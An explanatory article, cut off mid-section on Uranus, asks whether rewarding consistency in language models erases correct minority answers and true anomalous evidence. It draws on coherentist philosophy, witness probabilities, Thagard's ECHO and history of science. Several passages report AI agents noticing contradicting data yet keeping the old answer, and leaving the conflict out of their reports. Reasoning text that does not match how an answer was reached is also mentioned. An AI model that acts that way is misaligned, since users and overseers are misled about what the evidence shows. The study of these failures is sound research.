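# Does Rewarding Consistency Make AI Models Discard True but Anomalous Evidence?

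## What is coherence pressure, and where are models rewarded for consistency?

Coherence pressure is a training signal or inference rule that favours a model's outputs because they agree with other outputs or beliefs, without checking them against the world. Large language models write answers using statistical patterns learned from enormous amounts of text. Checking whether those answers are true requires a person, a measurement or a reference solution, which may not be available for hard questions. Because checking whether answers agree with one another requires only more computing, researchers have built a family of methods that use agreement as a substitute for correctness.

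Consistency often works as a proxy for correctness, since errors tend to vary while correct answers agree. But some true claims do not fit a model's other outputs or its expectations, and a rule based only on consistency cannot distinguish them from errors.

### How a model answers and how it learns

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how models are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it) to reduce its mistakes. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task, which developers then refine in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers it should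 give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely and others less likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check against a known result. Agreement-based training uses the same reinforcement learning process with a different source of reward.

After training, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Above zero, the same question can produce different answers on different tries, and each try is called a sample.

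It helps to think of a model's answer as the spread of answers it gives over repeated tries. Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic problem sixteen times, giving 42 eleven times and 36 five times. Here 36 is a minority answer, one that the model gives less often than its most common answer. The counts don't show which answer is right.

Even when all of a model's sampled answers agree, they can be wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that models had answered wrongly at temperature zero and drew fifteen more samples for each. For some questions, all sixteen answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many unanimous errors or slightly more.

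### Consistency, coherence and anomaly

"Consistency" has several meanings in this field. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) lists, among others, respect for negation (a model that accepts a claim should reject its denial) and giving the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing. It also lists "factual consistency", which in work on summarising usually means that a summary does not contradict its source document, something outside the model. Here the word is used more narrowly, to mean that a set of answers or beliefs contains no contradictions, or that a model gives the same answer across samples or prompts.

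Coherence requires more than consistency. In a coherent set of beliefs, each belief makes the others more likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2+2=4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. These beliefs are consistent but not coherent, because none supports the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates coherence with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. No claim follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely if the others are true.

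Now suppose that John was abroad that day and that the money came from the sale of a car. The three claims are still consistent and still support one another, but the one that matters is false. A set of claims can therefore be both consistent and coherent and still be wrong. Philosophers have long disputed whether agreement among beliefs is evidence of their truth at all.

A fourth item in the file might be a border stamp that puts John in another country on the day of the robbery. The stamp is an anomaly, a result or report that does not fit what one otherwise believes. An anomaly may be true or false, and the stamp could be a forgery. (The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the word more narrowly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, for especially worrying puzzles that a science's accepted framework fails to solve.) One of the criteria of coherence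 that the philosopher Laurence BonJour proposed in 1985 is that unexplained anomalies lower the coherence of a system of beliefs. A detective can restore coherence by explaining the stamp, which may mean giving up the theory that John did it, or by taking the stamp out of the file. Either change will raise a score that measures only how well the remaining claims fit together.

### Where agreement earns a reward

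The plainest case is self-consistency decoding, also called majority voting, in which the software samples many answers to one question and returns the most common. The model above would therefore answer 42. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* that the vote often fails to select correct answers that are already among the samples.

Training can also use the vote as a reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that uses the winning answer as a pseudo-label, a label that the model produced itself and that training treats as correct.

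A third method, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), chooses labels for a whole collection of items at once. It searches for labels with high mutual predictability, meaning that the model can predict each label well from all the others.

Finally, consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt that contains an added cue the same way it answers the prompt without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to stop models from agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

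*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) explicitly states the reasoning behind such rewards: a strong model should reach the same final answer whichever route its reasoning takes, and training can encourage this even when nobody knows the true answer. The paper's reward is the negative of the entropy of the sampled answers. Entropy measures spread, and it is zero when every sample agrees. For the eleven-to-five split, the reward is about −0.62 (using natural logarithms). It would rise to zero, the maximum, if all sixteen answers were 42 or if all sixteen were 36. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, and from an eleven-to-five start, fewer answers have to change to reach agreement on 42 than on 36.

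Some training rewards combine coherence pressure with a check for correctness. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) addresses the problem that models sometimes change their choice in a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. It adds a bonus for making the same choice in every order to a separate reward for being right. When the model judges between two responses, a correct choice earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Agreement across the two orders adds a weighted point, and disagreement subtracts it. As long as that weight stays below one, a correct choice that differs from the choice in the other order still scores higher than a wrong choice that matches. How much harm the coherence pressure can do depends on the balance between the two rewards.

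Models may also favour claims that fit with other information even when they aren't explicitly rewarded for agreement. A model summarising ten documents has to decide how to treat one that contradicts the other nine. An AI agent, meaning a model that runs code and uses tools in a loop, starts analysing a dataset with expectations from its training. Either may favour the familiar account, and the cause could be ordinary prior knowledge.

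### What can go missing, and how

Three things can be lost in these settings. The first is a correct minority answer among a model's own samples, like the 36 if 36 is right. The second is a true exception in a set of labels, an item that breaks the pattern of its neighbours. Giving every item the same label makes the labels very easy to predict from one another but erases every exception, which is why Wen and colleagues add a rule against contradictory labels. The third is evidence from outside the model, such as a document, a user's correction or a measurement. Results about one kind do not carry over to another, so a vote that drops minority answers shows little about whether the same model would ignore a measurement.

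A model can also lose anomalous evidence in four ways. The first is failing to notice the anomaly, and the second is noticing it but not acting on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) defines this second pattern as a run in which the agent's observations reflect a change in the data but its answer does not. In one test, Zhang and Li deleted from the dataset the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, then asked an agent to name that gene. The agent remarked that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list but still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left". The benchmark marked this answer as fully correct.

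A model may also notice an anomaly but leave it out of its report. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence in a dataset, most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. It is hard to tell whether the agent overlooked the reversal in those runs or noticed it but didn't report it. Reading what the agent's code returned at each step narrows the possibilities, though a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

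The fourth way is to train the anomaly away, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. *SIMIT* (2026) shows formally that if the majority answer is wrong and only the majority answer earns a reward, an exact update leaves the correct answer less probable than before. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematical model, where every update stays anchored to the original probabilities, further updates do not lower that probability any more. The experimental results of Lin and colleagues look worse, as correct answers that won votes early in training later almost disappeared. Training an anomaly away differs from the other losses because retraining changes the model's weights, and the earlier model cannot be recovered unless someone kept the old ones. An unreported measurement, by contrast, is still in the data file, where somebody else may find it.

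### Judging a filter by both of its errors

Much anomalous evidence should be discarded, because instruments fail, users misremember, and a stray sample is often just an arithmetic error. Any rule that sorts anomalies therefore has four possible outcomes, since it can keep or discard an anomaly that is either true or mistaken.

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Anomaly is true** | Right: the exception can still correct the beliefs around it | Error: real evidence is lost |
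| **Anomaly is false** | Error: a mistake stays in and may mislead | Right: noise is gone |

"Kept" here means kept on the record, not necessarily believed. A detective can doubt the border stamp, go on suspecting John and still leave the stamp in the file. Keeping an anomaly on the record without explaining it or yet changing one's beliefs because of it is called abeyance. Abeyance makes the error in the bottom left less harmful, because a false report given little weight does less damage than one that everybody acts on. The harm from the error in the top right can't be reduced this way once the evidence is gone.

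A single accuracy figure can hide that error. Suppose 90 of 100 anomalies are false. A filter that discards all 100 is right 90 times but loses all ten true ones. A second filter that discards 80 of the false ones and two of the true ones is right only 88 times, but it keeps eight true findings. So an evaluation has to report two rates, the share of true anomalies discarded and the share of false ones discarded.

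Many experiments cover only one row of the table. When Irpan and colleagues test whether models give way to users, the user always favours a wrong answer, so the score measures how well a model discards false input. A model that ignored every user opinion, including correct ones, would get a perfect score. Irpan and colleagues warn that such models might learn to ignore too much.

### What it takes to blame the reward

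If a model discards true anomalies, that doesn't show that rewarding consistency caused it to. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce outputs with a given property and then to judge whether their own outputs had it. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical errors, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. This is a warning against choosing a model for its consistency. But the models come from several companies and differ in size, data and training, any of which could produce both the self-consistency and the errors.

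Showing that the reward caused the loss requires comparing the same model with and without the reward. This is easy for voting, because the same batch of samples can be used with or without the vote. For training, it means starting two copies from the same weights and rewarding only one for agreement. Lin and colleagues compared one model before and after training, problem by problem, and found problems that had lost their right answers while the average score held steady or rose. This is only partial evidence, because any reinforcement learning on those problems might have narrowed the model's answers. A better control is a copy trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, with its reward based on known solutions.

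When the anomaly comes from outside the model, a test must also vary the evidence. Zhang and Li prove that two agents can produce identical records on one dataset, including every step and the final answer, and still respond differently when the data change. A single run therefore can't show that the answer depended on the data. They propose running the same agent on versions of the data with the evidence intact, removed or reversed.

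These requirements describe an experiment in which two copies of a model, one trained for agreement and one not, face the same mixture of true and false anomalies. If the copy trained for agreement discards more of the true ones, the reward is the cause. If both discard them equally, the cause is something they share, and removing the reward will not help. Zhang and Li's work suggests such a shared cause. When they replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, so that the agents could no longer rely on what they already knew about those genes, the same agents followed reversed evidence far more often.

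## Is agreement among beliefs evidence that they are true?

The three claims about John and the robbery support one another. Coherentists and their critics disagree about whether that support is a reason to believe them. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from an older view, that a claim is made true by fitting into a coherent system. Modern coherentists typically hold only the first view. They usually think a belief is true if it matches the facts, so they have to explain why beliefs that fit together should also match the facts.

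### The regress problem

One motivation for coherentism is a puzzle about how beliefs are justified. Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well and did well on earlier exams. But she needs reasons for believing those things too, and then reasons for those reasons. If the chain never ends, she needs infinitely many beliefs, and if it loops back, she ends up using a claim to defend itself.

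Foundationalists answer that the chain stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. For Descartes these were self-evident truths. Later foundationalists make the weaker claim that experience gives some beliefs some support, which further evidence can overturn. Critics such as the philosopher Donald Davidson reply that nobody has explained how an experience, which is not itself a belief, can justify one.

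Laurence BonJour argued in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified by being coherent enough. A single belief is justified only because it belongs to such a system, so justification is not linear. *Lectures on BonJour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* explains that, on BonJour's account, everyday arguments look linear because people soon reach premises that everyone in the conversation accepts, and stop there. Those premises serve as foundations only for that conversation.

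Membership in a coherent system can't be quite enough to justify a belief, though, because the belief may be the one member that doesn't fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the belief must also add to the system's coherence. The border stamp in John's file doesn't meet this condition, since it lowers the coherence of everything around it. If coherence were the only source of justification, a true anomaly would have no justification until somebody explained it.

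### A coherent story with no contact with the world

The isolation objection to the theory is that if coherence is purely a relation among beliefs, a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have nothing to do with the world. There could also be many equally coherent systems that are incompatible with one another. The philosopher Susan Haack compares justified beliefs to the entries in a crossword, where the clues stand for experience and the crossing entries for one's other beliefs. Two people who ignore the clues can fill the same grid with different words that cross properly, so the crossings alone can't settle which grid is right.

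BonJour replied with an Observation Requirement, which says that any justified system of beliefs about the world must contain "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs that are likely to be true according to the system itself. As BonJour (1997) recalls in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, these are beliefs that a person simply finds herself with and doesn't infer from other beliefs, as when someone glances at the window and believes that it is raining. The system was supposed to justify such a belief from within, because it also contains the belief that spontaneous beliefs of this kind are usually true.

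An invented system can meet this requirement merely by including the claims that spontaneous beliefs occur, that they are reliable, and that they report whatever the inventor likes. BonJour had answered in the book that somebody must actually hold and use the system, and that an invented one would soon break down in use because the expected observations wouldn't occur. By 1997 BonJour thought this answer failed. To check whether the observations occur, a person has to be directly aware of which beliefs she has and how they arose, and that awareness is a source of justification other than coherence. Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, states the problem as a dilemma. If the theory requires only that people believe some of their beliefs come from experience, it is coherentist but doesn't guarantee any input from the world. If it requires that some actually do, it guarantees that input but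 is no longer coherentist.

BonJour gave up pure coherentism but still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist part. Haack's theory, foundherentism, requires both experiential evidence and mutual support among beliefs.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, makes the same objection using results from a language model. The model tuned a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and explained each change it made. Its changes succeeded 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the hardware measurements. In one run, it tried to speed up a program by reducing how often the processor failed to find data in its fastest memory. The program got up to 1.3% faster, but the failure rate stayed at about 22.2%. On a second task, adjusting the settings used to train a neural network, 90% of the explanations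 matched the measurements. Chacón Sartori judges the explanations coherent on both tasks, so a reader who relied on coherence alone would have trusted both sets equally.

Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 percentage points in these figures, partly because the hardware counters miss some of what happens inside a processor. The experiment also concerns short written explanations, which are much smaller than the whole system of beliefs BonJour had in mind.

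### Lewis's witnesses

A more modest claim for coherence survives the isolation objection. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence by itself. But a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so it would be a strange coincidence if several told the same one. The best explanation of their agreement is that the story is true. Lewis thought memories work the same way. A dim recollection from the age of five has little credibility alone, but it may become highly probable if enough other recollections fit with it.

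To check the argument with numbers, suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.3, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If Smith did it, a witness names Smith with probability 0.3. If somebody else did it, a witness names Smith with probability 0.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.078. A report naming Smith is therefore about 3.86 times as likely if Smith is guilty as if Smith is innocent.

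Smith's odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by 3.86. After one report the odds are about 0.43 to 1, a probability of 0.30. After two they are about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 0.62. Two witnesses therefore make Smith's guilt more likely than not, even though these witnesses are wrong 70% of the time.

| Reports | Probability that Smith did it |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
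| One witness names Smith | 0.30 |
| Two independent witnesses name Smith | 0.62 |
| Three independent witnesses name Smith | 0.86 |
| Two name Smith, but the second always copies the first | 0.30 |
| Two name Smith, but the second copies the first half the time | 0.34 |
| Two name Smith, but both choose names at random | 0.10 |
| Two independent witnesses name Smith and a third names Jones | 0.56 |

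The gain from agreement depends on the witnesses being independent, and it shrinks quickly as they become less so. Their reports are independent if, once we know whether Smith did it, learning what the first witness reported does not change the probability of what the second will report. A second witness who always copies the first adds nothing, because the second report would have named Smith whether or not Smith was guilty. Copying only half the time removes most of the gain. Witnesses can also lack independence without ever talking to each other. Two strangers with the same prejudice against Smith may agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the robbery, which makes systematic bias much harder to detect than random noise.

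In the last row, the third witness gives an anomalous report, which disagrees with the other two and is probably wrong. Even so, it raises the probability that Jones did it to 0.14, above the initial 0.10. Discarding the report would lower that probability to 0.04 and raise Smith's back to 0.62.

Lewis held that each witness's report needs some credibility of its own before agreement can add to it. BonJour argued in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if no report had any credibility of its own. On the standard probabilistic formulation of the dispute, Lewis was right. A witness choosing at random who has a 0.1 probability of naming Smith if he is guilty has the same probability of naming him if he is innocent. Each such report therefore multiplies the odds of Smith's guilt by one, and no number of them will change those odds. According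 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer published the first argument of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

Huemer later changed his mind about what the proof shows. He now thinks that a "worthless" report should mean one that supports nothing when the other witness does not back it up, so two together might still support something. With that definition and a looser definition of independence, he showed that agreement between worthless reports can provide support, but not that it must. According to the encyclopedia entry, the standard definitions have proved useful elsewhere in philosophy and computer science, so replacing them only here has a drawback.

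### Putting a number on coherence

If agreement can raise the probability of a story, perhaps more agreement raises it further. Testing this requires a measure of coherence, and several now exist. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin use three of them to simulate scientists who reject evidence that would make their beliefs less coherent.

Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999 to measure coherence by asking how much more often the claims are true together than they would be if they had nothing to do with one another. For two claims A and B:

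coherence = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

A score of 1 means the claims are unrelated, a higher score means they support each other, and a lower score means they conflict. Suppose a single robber is among ten equally likely suspects. Two reports that Smith did it score 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. Two reports that "Smith, Jones or Brown did it" score 0.3 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3), or about 3.3. One report naming Smith and another naming Jones score 0, since both can't be true.

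Some people will feel that the first two pairs are equally coherent, because the witnesses agree completely in both. A rival measure, which David Glass and Olsson each proposed in 2002, does score them equally. It divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is, which gives 1 for both pairs. Olsson suggested that this measure shows how far claims agree, while Shogenji's shows how striking the agreement is.

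Both measures depend only on what the witnesses report, not on how they came to report it. Two reports naming Smith score 10 on Shogenji's measure whether the witnesses are independent, one is copying the other, or both are guessing. But the probability that Smith did it is 0.62 in the first case, 0.30 in the second and 0.10 in the third. A coherence score therefore can't be a guide to truth unless we already know that the sources are independent and at least slightly reliable.

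In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised another difficulty, which arises even with good sources. Adding a claim can make a set of claims more coherent but less probable. Suppose Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together poorly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. But all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone, because the third could be false even if the first two are true.

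Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that this leaves out the evidence. Rick's report has arrived, and it may make the other two more believable. The relevant probability is that of the claims given all the reports, and by that measure a longer and more coherent set can be more probable. The answer works because Rick is a source. An explanation that somebody invents to tidy up the story also makes it more coherent, but no report supports the extra claim.

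### The impossibility results

By this stage, nobody expected coherence to guarantee truth. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in a 2003 book, and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), each proved that no measure of coherence can even guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable. This holds even when the sources are independent, each has some credibility, and the sources for one set are as reliable as those for the other.

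Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that four assumptions contradict one another:

- Coherence belongs to sets of claims of any size, and not only to single claims measured against background beliefs.
- It depends only on the probabilities of the claims.
- Any two sets can be ranked, so that one is more coherent than the other or they are equally coherent.
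- The more coherent set is the more probable one, other things being equal.

Their proof compares two sets of three claims, each claim reported by a different witness. Before any witness reports, both sets have a 5% chance that all three claims are true. The sets differ in how many claims are likely to be false. In the first set, there is a 30% chance that exactly one claim is false, a 10% chance that exactly two are, and a 55% chance that all three are. In the second set, those chances are 20%, 70% and 5%.

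To find the probability that all three claims are true once the reports are in, let aᵢ be the chance that exactly i claims are false, and let r be the witnesses' reliability. Reliability is 1 minus a ratio, the chance of getting a report when the claim is false divided by the chance of getting it when the claim is true. The answer is

a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + a₃(1 − r)³)

The version for two claims also gives 0.62 for the two independent witnesses against Smith. When r is 0.9, the second set is more probable than the first (0.65 against 0.61), but when r is 0.5, it is less probable (0.15 against 0.17). With very reliable witnesses, the main danger is that just one of them is wrong, which is less likely in the second set. With weaker witnesses, the chance of two errors starts to matter, and the second set does worse on that count.

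Coherence was supposed to depend only on the claims, so it can't change with the reliability of the witnesses. The fourth assumption fails at 0.9 if the first set is more coherent, and at 0.5 if the second is. Bovens and Hartmann would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked, since some pairs may not be comparable. In another paper, they replace the single score with several components of coherence.

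There is a gap in this argument, which Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points out. A measure that gave the two sets the same score would escape, because it would never call either one more coherent. Olsson's own theorem uses a simpler case, in which two witnesses make exactly the same claim. Nobody knows how good they are. Each is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or completely unreliable, in which case the witness makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's own prior probability, h. Given both reports, the probability of the claim is

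(h + r(1 − h))² ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))

In the ten-suspect example, whether the more coherent pair of reports is more likely to be true depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. One pair names Smith (h = 0.1, with a Shogenji score of 10), and the other names "Smith, Jones or Brown" (h = 0.3, with a score of 3.3). If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, the first pair's claim has a probability of 0.93 and the second's 0.89. If each has only a 10% chance, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.45, so the less coherent pair is more likely to be true. Agreement on a very specific claim is hard to attribute to chance when the witnesses are likely to be reliable, but the claim's low starting probability matters more when they are not.

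Olsson proves that a reversal of this kind can be found for every measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement. The theorem does not apply to a measure that gives all these cases the same score, as the overlap measure does. But that score does not help us judge how likely the claim is, because the claim's probability in these cases can be almost anything.

The two theorems show that, without knowing how reliable the sources are, we can't assume as a general rule that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true. They don't change the witness calculation, in which two independent, slightly reliable witnesses raise Smith's probability from 0.10 to 0.62.

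Some philosophers accept the results and look for a more limited use for coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the well-known measures of coherence, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. That would make coherence a decent rule of thumb, though it would not show which cases are the exceptions. Incoherence may also be more useful than coherence, as a sign that some belief in the set needs to be re-examined.

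Others attack the premises. One option is to hold more things equal when comparing two sets. The two theorems already differ in this respect, since Bovens and Hartmann keep the prior probability of the whole set fixed and Olsson lets it vary. Keeping it fixed is enough to remove the contradiction for sets of two claims. But if philosophers keep adding conditions, coherence will end up tracking truth by definition. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against Coherence* questions a different premise, that coherence depends only on probabilities. Coherentists have also cared about whether some beliefs explain others, and explanation may not reduce to probability.

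### ECHO and the standing of observations

Paul Thagard built his theory of coherence on explanation, and in 1989 he turned it into a computer program called ECHO. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, describes how it works. A person gives the program a list of claims and marks which of them report observations. The person also enters which hypotheses explain which claims, and which claims contradict each other. ECHO then goes through these steps:

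1. It creates a unit for each claim. A unit has an activation between −1 (full rejection) and 1 (full acceptance), and usually starts at 0.
2. It puts a positive link, normally with a weight of 0.04, between a hypothesis and whatever the hypothesis explains. Hypotheses that explain something jointly also get a link to one another. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker its links.
3. It puts a negative link, normally −0.06, between claims that contradict each other. In later versions, rival explanations of the same fact get one too, unless something connects them. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped to kill the dinosaurs, but scientists generally treat them as competitors.
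4. It links every observation to a special evidence unit, whose activation is always 1.
5. It updates all the units together, again and again, until they settle. Each unit loses 5% of its activation per round. It also adds up its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link, and moves towards 1 if the total is positive and towards −1 if it is negative.

The fourth step implements what Thagard calls data priority: claims that describe the results of observation "have a degree of acceptability on their own". He argues that people have learned from experience that observations are usually right, so it makes sense to believe them unless there is a substantial reason not to. Data priority is ECHO's answer to the isolation objection. All activation starts from the evidence unit, so a made-up story with no observations in it gets none, however well its parts fit together. The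 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes Thagard's theory as a weak form of foundationalism rather than pure coherentism.

ECHO can still reject an observation. With the usual weights, an observation linked only to the evidence unit settles at about 0.44. Suppose it also contradicts a hypothesis that explains three other observations by itself. Applying the update rule until the values stop changing puts the hypothesis at about 0.54 and the contradicting observation at 0.13, so ECHO accepts both, the observation only weakly. If the hypothesis explains ten observations, it settles at about 0.83 and the contradicting one drops to −0.17, which counts as rejection. ECHO accepts the contradicting observation when the hypothesis explains four others, but rejects it when the hypothesis explains five.

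A faulty reading and a real discovery with the same links would both get −0.17, because the calculation doesn't take into account whether an observation is true. The exact tipping point depends on the weights, which Thagard chose because they made the network settle quickly and without oscillating. It is therefore not a rule about how many observations ought to outweigh one.

Moving from probability to explanation may not avoid the impossibility results. Olsson doubts that it does, because Thagard showed that ECHO's networks can in principle be translated into probabilistic ones, so the results may well apply to them too. Ted Poston argued in 2021 that at least the proof against BonJour, about worthless witnesses, depends on the probabilistic framework and does not apply to Thagard's theory.

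Rejection in ECHO is also reversible. The rejected observation keeps its unit and its link to the evidence unit, so it still receives a little support in every round. If someone later adds a hypothesis that explains both the ten observations and the rejected one, the rejected one gains a second positive link, which is enough to raise its activation above zero. If the program had deleted the unit when its activation fell, the new hypothesis would have explained only the same ten observations as the old one.

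## What has science done with true results that did not fit?

ECHO keeps an observation that it has rejected, so a better hypothesis can later lead ECHO to accept it. Scientists have sometimes kept awkward results in the same way, but at other times they have discarded them or failed to notice them.

### Kuhn and Duhem on misfits

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science". They take an accepted framework, or "paradigm", for granted and use it to solve puzzles, such as calculating an orbit more precisely. Results that don't fit turn up constantly. "There are always some discrepancies", Kuhn wrote, in a passage quoted in Chinn and Brewer's *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993). Scientists usually suspect the instrument, the calculation or their own skill, and someone usually solves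 the problem later without changing the framework. An anomaly becomes serious when repeated attempts to resolve it fail. Even then, Kuhn thought, scientists keep the old framework until they have another to replace it.

Kuhn didn't see it as a failing when scientists set discrepancies aside. A scientist who stopped to investigate every one would finish very little. Detailed expectations also help people notice anomalies, because a result can surprise only someone who expected something else.

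The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already given a logical reason why a misfit settles so little. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs the law of gravitation (L), but also a list of further assumptions (A₁ to Aₙ) about the masses of the other planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere, the telescope and the clock. If the planet turns up somewhere else, all that follows is

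not (L and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)

At least one item on the list is false, but scientists can't tell which by logic alone. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later wrote that they choose by protecting a hard core of central claims and adjusting the "protective belt" of lesser assumptions around it.

### Red spades and black hearts

Kuhn compared the discovery of an anomaly to an experiment with playing cards. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five cards each. Between one and four of the five had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. They showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

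Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick one. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but still could not recognise about 10% of the trick cards after one second.

In the meantime, all but one of the students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one at least once, calling a red six of spades the six of hearts, for example. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half of the students compromised between red and black, describing the red spades and clubs as purple, brown or black in red light. Sixteen became confused, and one of them was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Six students noticed that the symbols were the wrong way up for the suit they thought they were seeing, and four of them went on to identify their card.

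Students did better once they had seen a few trick cards. They needed 360 milliseconds for a trick card if it was the first card of any kind, 230 if one other trick card had come before it, and 84 if two or three had. These can't all be plain averages consistent with the overall figure of 114, because at most half of the trick cards came after two others. The trend is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers. Practice with normal cards did not produce this improvement, so Bruner and Postman credit most of it to changed expectations, though their design did not fully separate expectations from practice.

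The interpretation that people resist incongruity is less secure than the experiment's fame suggests. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with mixed results. They called their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". People may just take longer to recognize an unfamiliar card.

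### Seven responses to anomalous data

When a result doesn't fit a theory, scientists can usually read it correctly, and they argue about what to do with it. Chinn and Brewer collected examples from the history of science, psychology and school classrooms, and sorted people's responses into seven types.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
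| Ignore | No | No | No | In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues reported excess iridium in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out, as evidence of a meteor or comet. At a later conference on mass extinctions, nobody mentioned iridium. |
| Reject | No | Explains them away | No | Astronomers blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw through it. |
| Exclude | Need not decide | No | No | For decades, any scientist could treat the jittering of tiny particles in water as a problem for some other field. |
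| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Astronomers left an oddity in Mercury's orbit unexplained. |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | Critics of Alvarez suggested that the iridium had seeped down from the limestone above. |
| Make peripheral changes | Yes | Yes | At the edges | An opponent of Galileo accepted that the moon had mountains, but placed them inside a perfectly smooth, transparent crystal sphere. |
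| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | At the core | Chemists gave up phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, for Lavoisier's oxygen. |

Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. Their results broadly supported it, but the researchers added an eighth response, in which a person says they are unsure whether the data are valid.

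In Chinn and Brewer's version of abeyance, a person keeps an unexplained anomaly on record and expects the existing theory to explain it one day. Even if that expectation is wrong, the data will still be there for another theory to explain.

The list classifies people's conclusions about data but doesn't cover what happens to the data itself. For example, a student can half believe a reading but never write it down, so the reading is lost.

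People also reject results easily when they have a general excuse for doing so. Chinn and Brewer describe a study of chemistry undergraduates whose laboratory results were correct but contradicted what they believed. 45% of the students said the data were wrong, and nearly half of those could name no specific fault. In another study, the psychologist Michael Gorman asked people to discover a rule and told them that results contradicting their guess had a 20% chance of being errors. They often rejected the contradictory results, apparently assuming that these were among the 20%.

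### Uranus and Mercury

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then found that earlier observers had recorded it as a star, as far back as 1690. When the astronomer Alexis Bouvard calculated tables of its motion in 1821, he could not find one orbit that fitted both the old sightings and the new ones. He based his tables on the new sightings and suspected that the old ones were inaccurate, but he left open the possibility that something unknown was acting on the planet.

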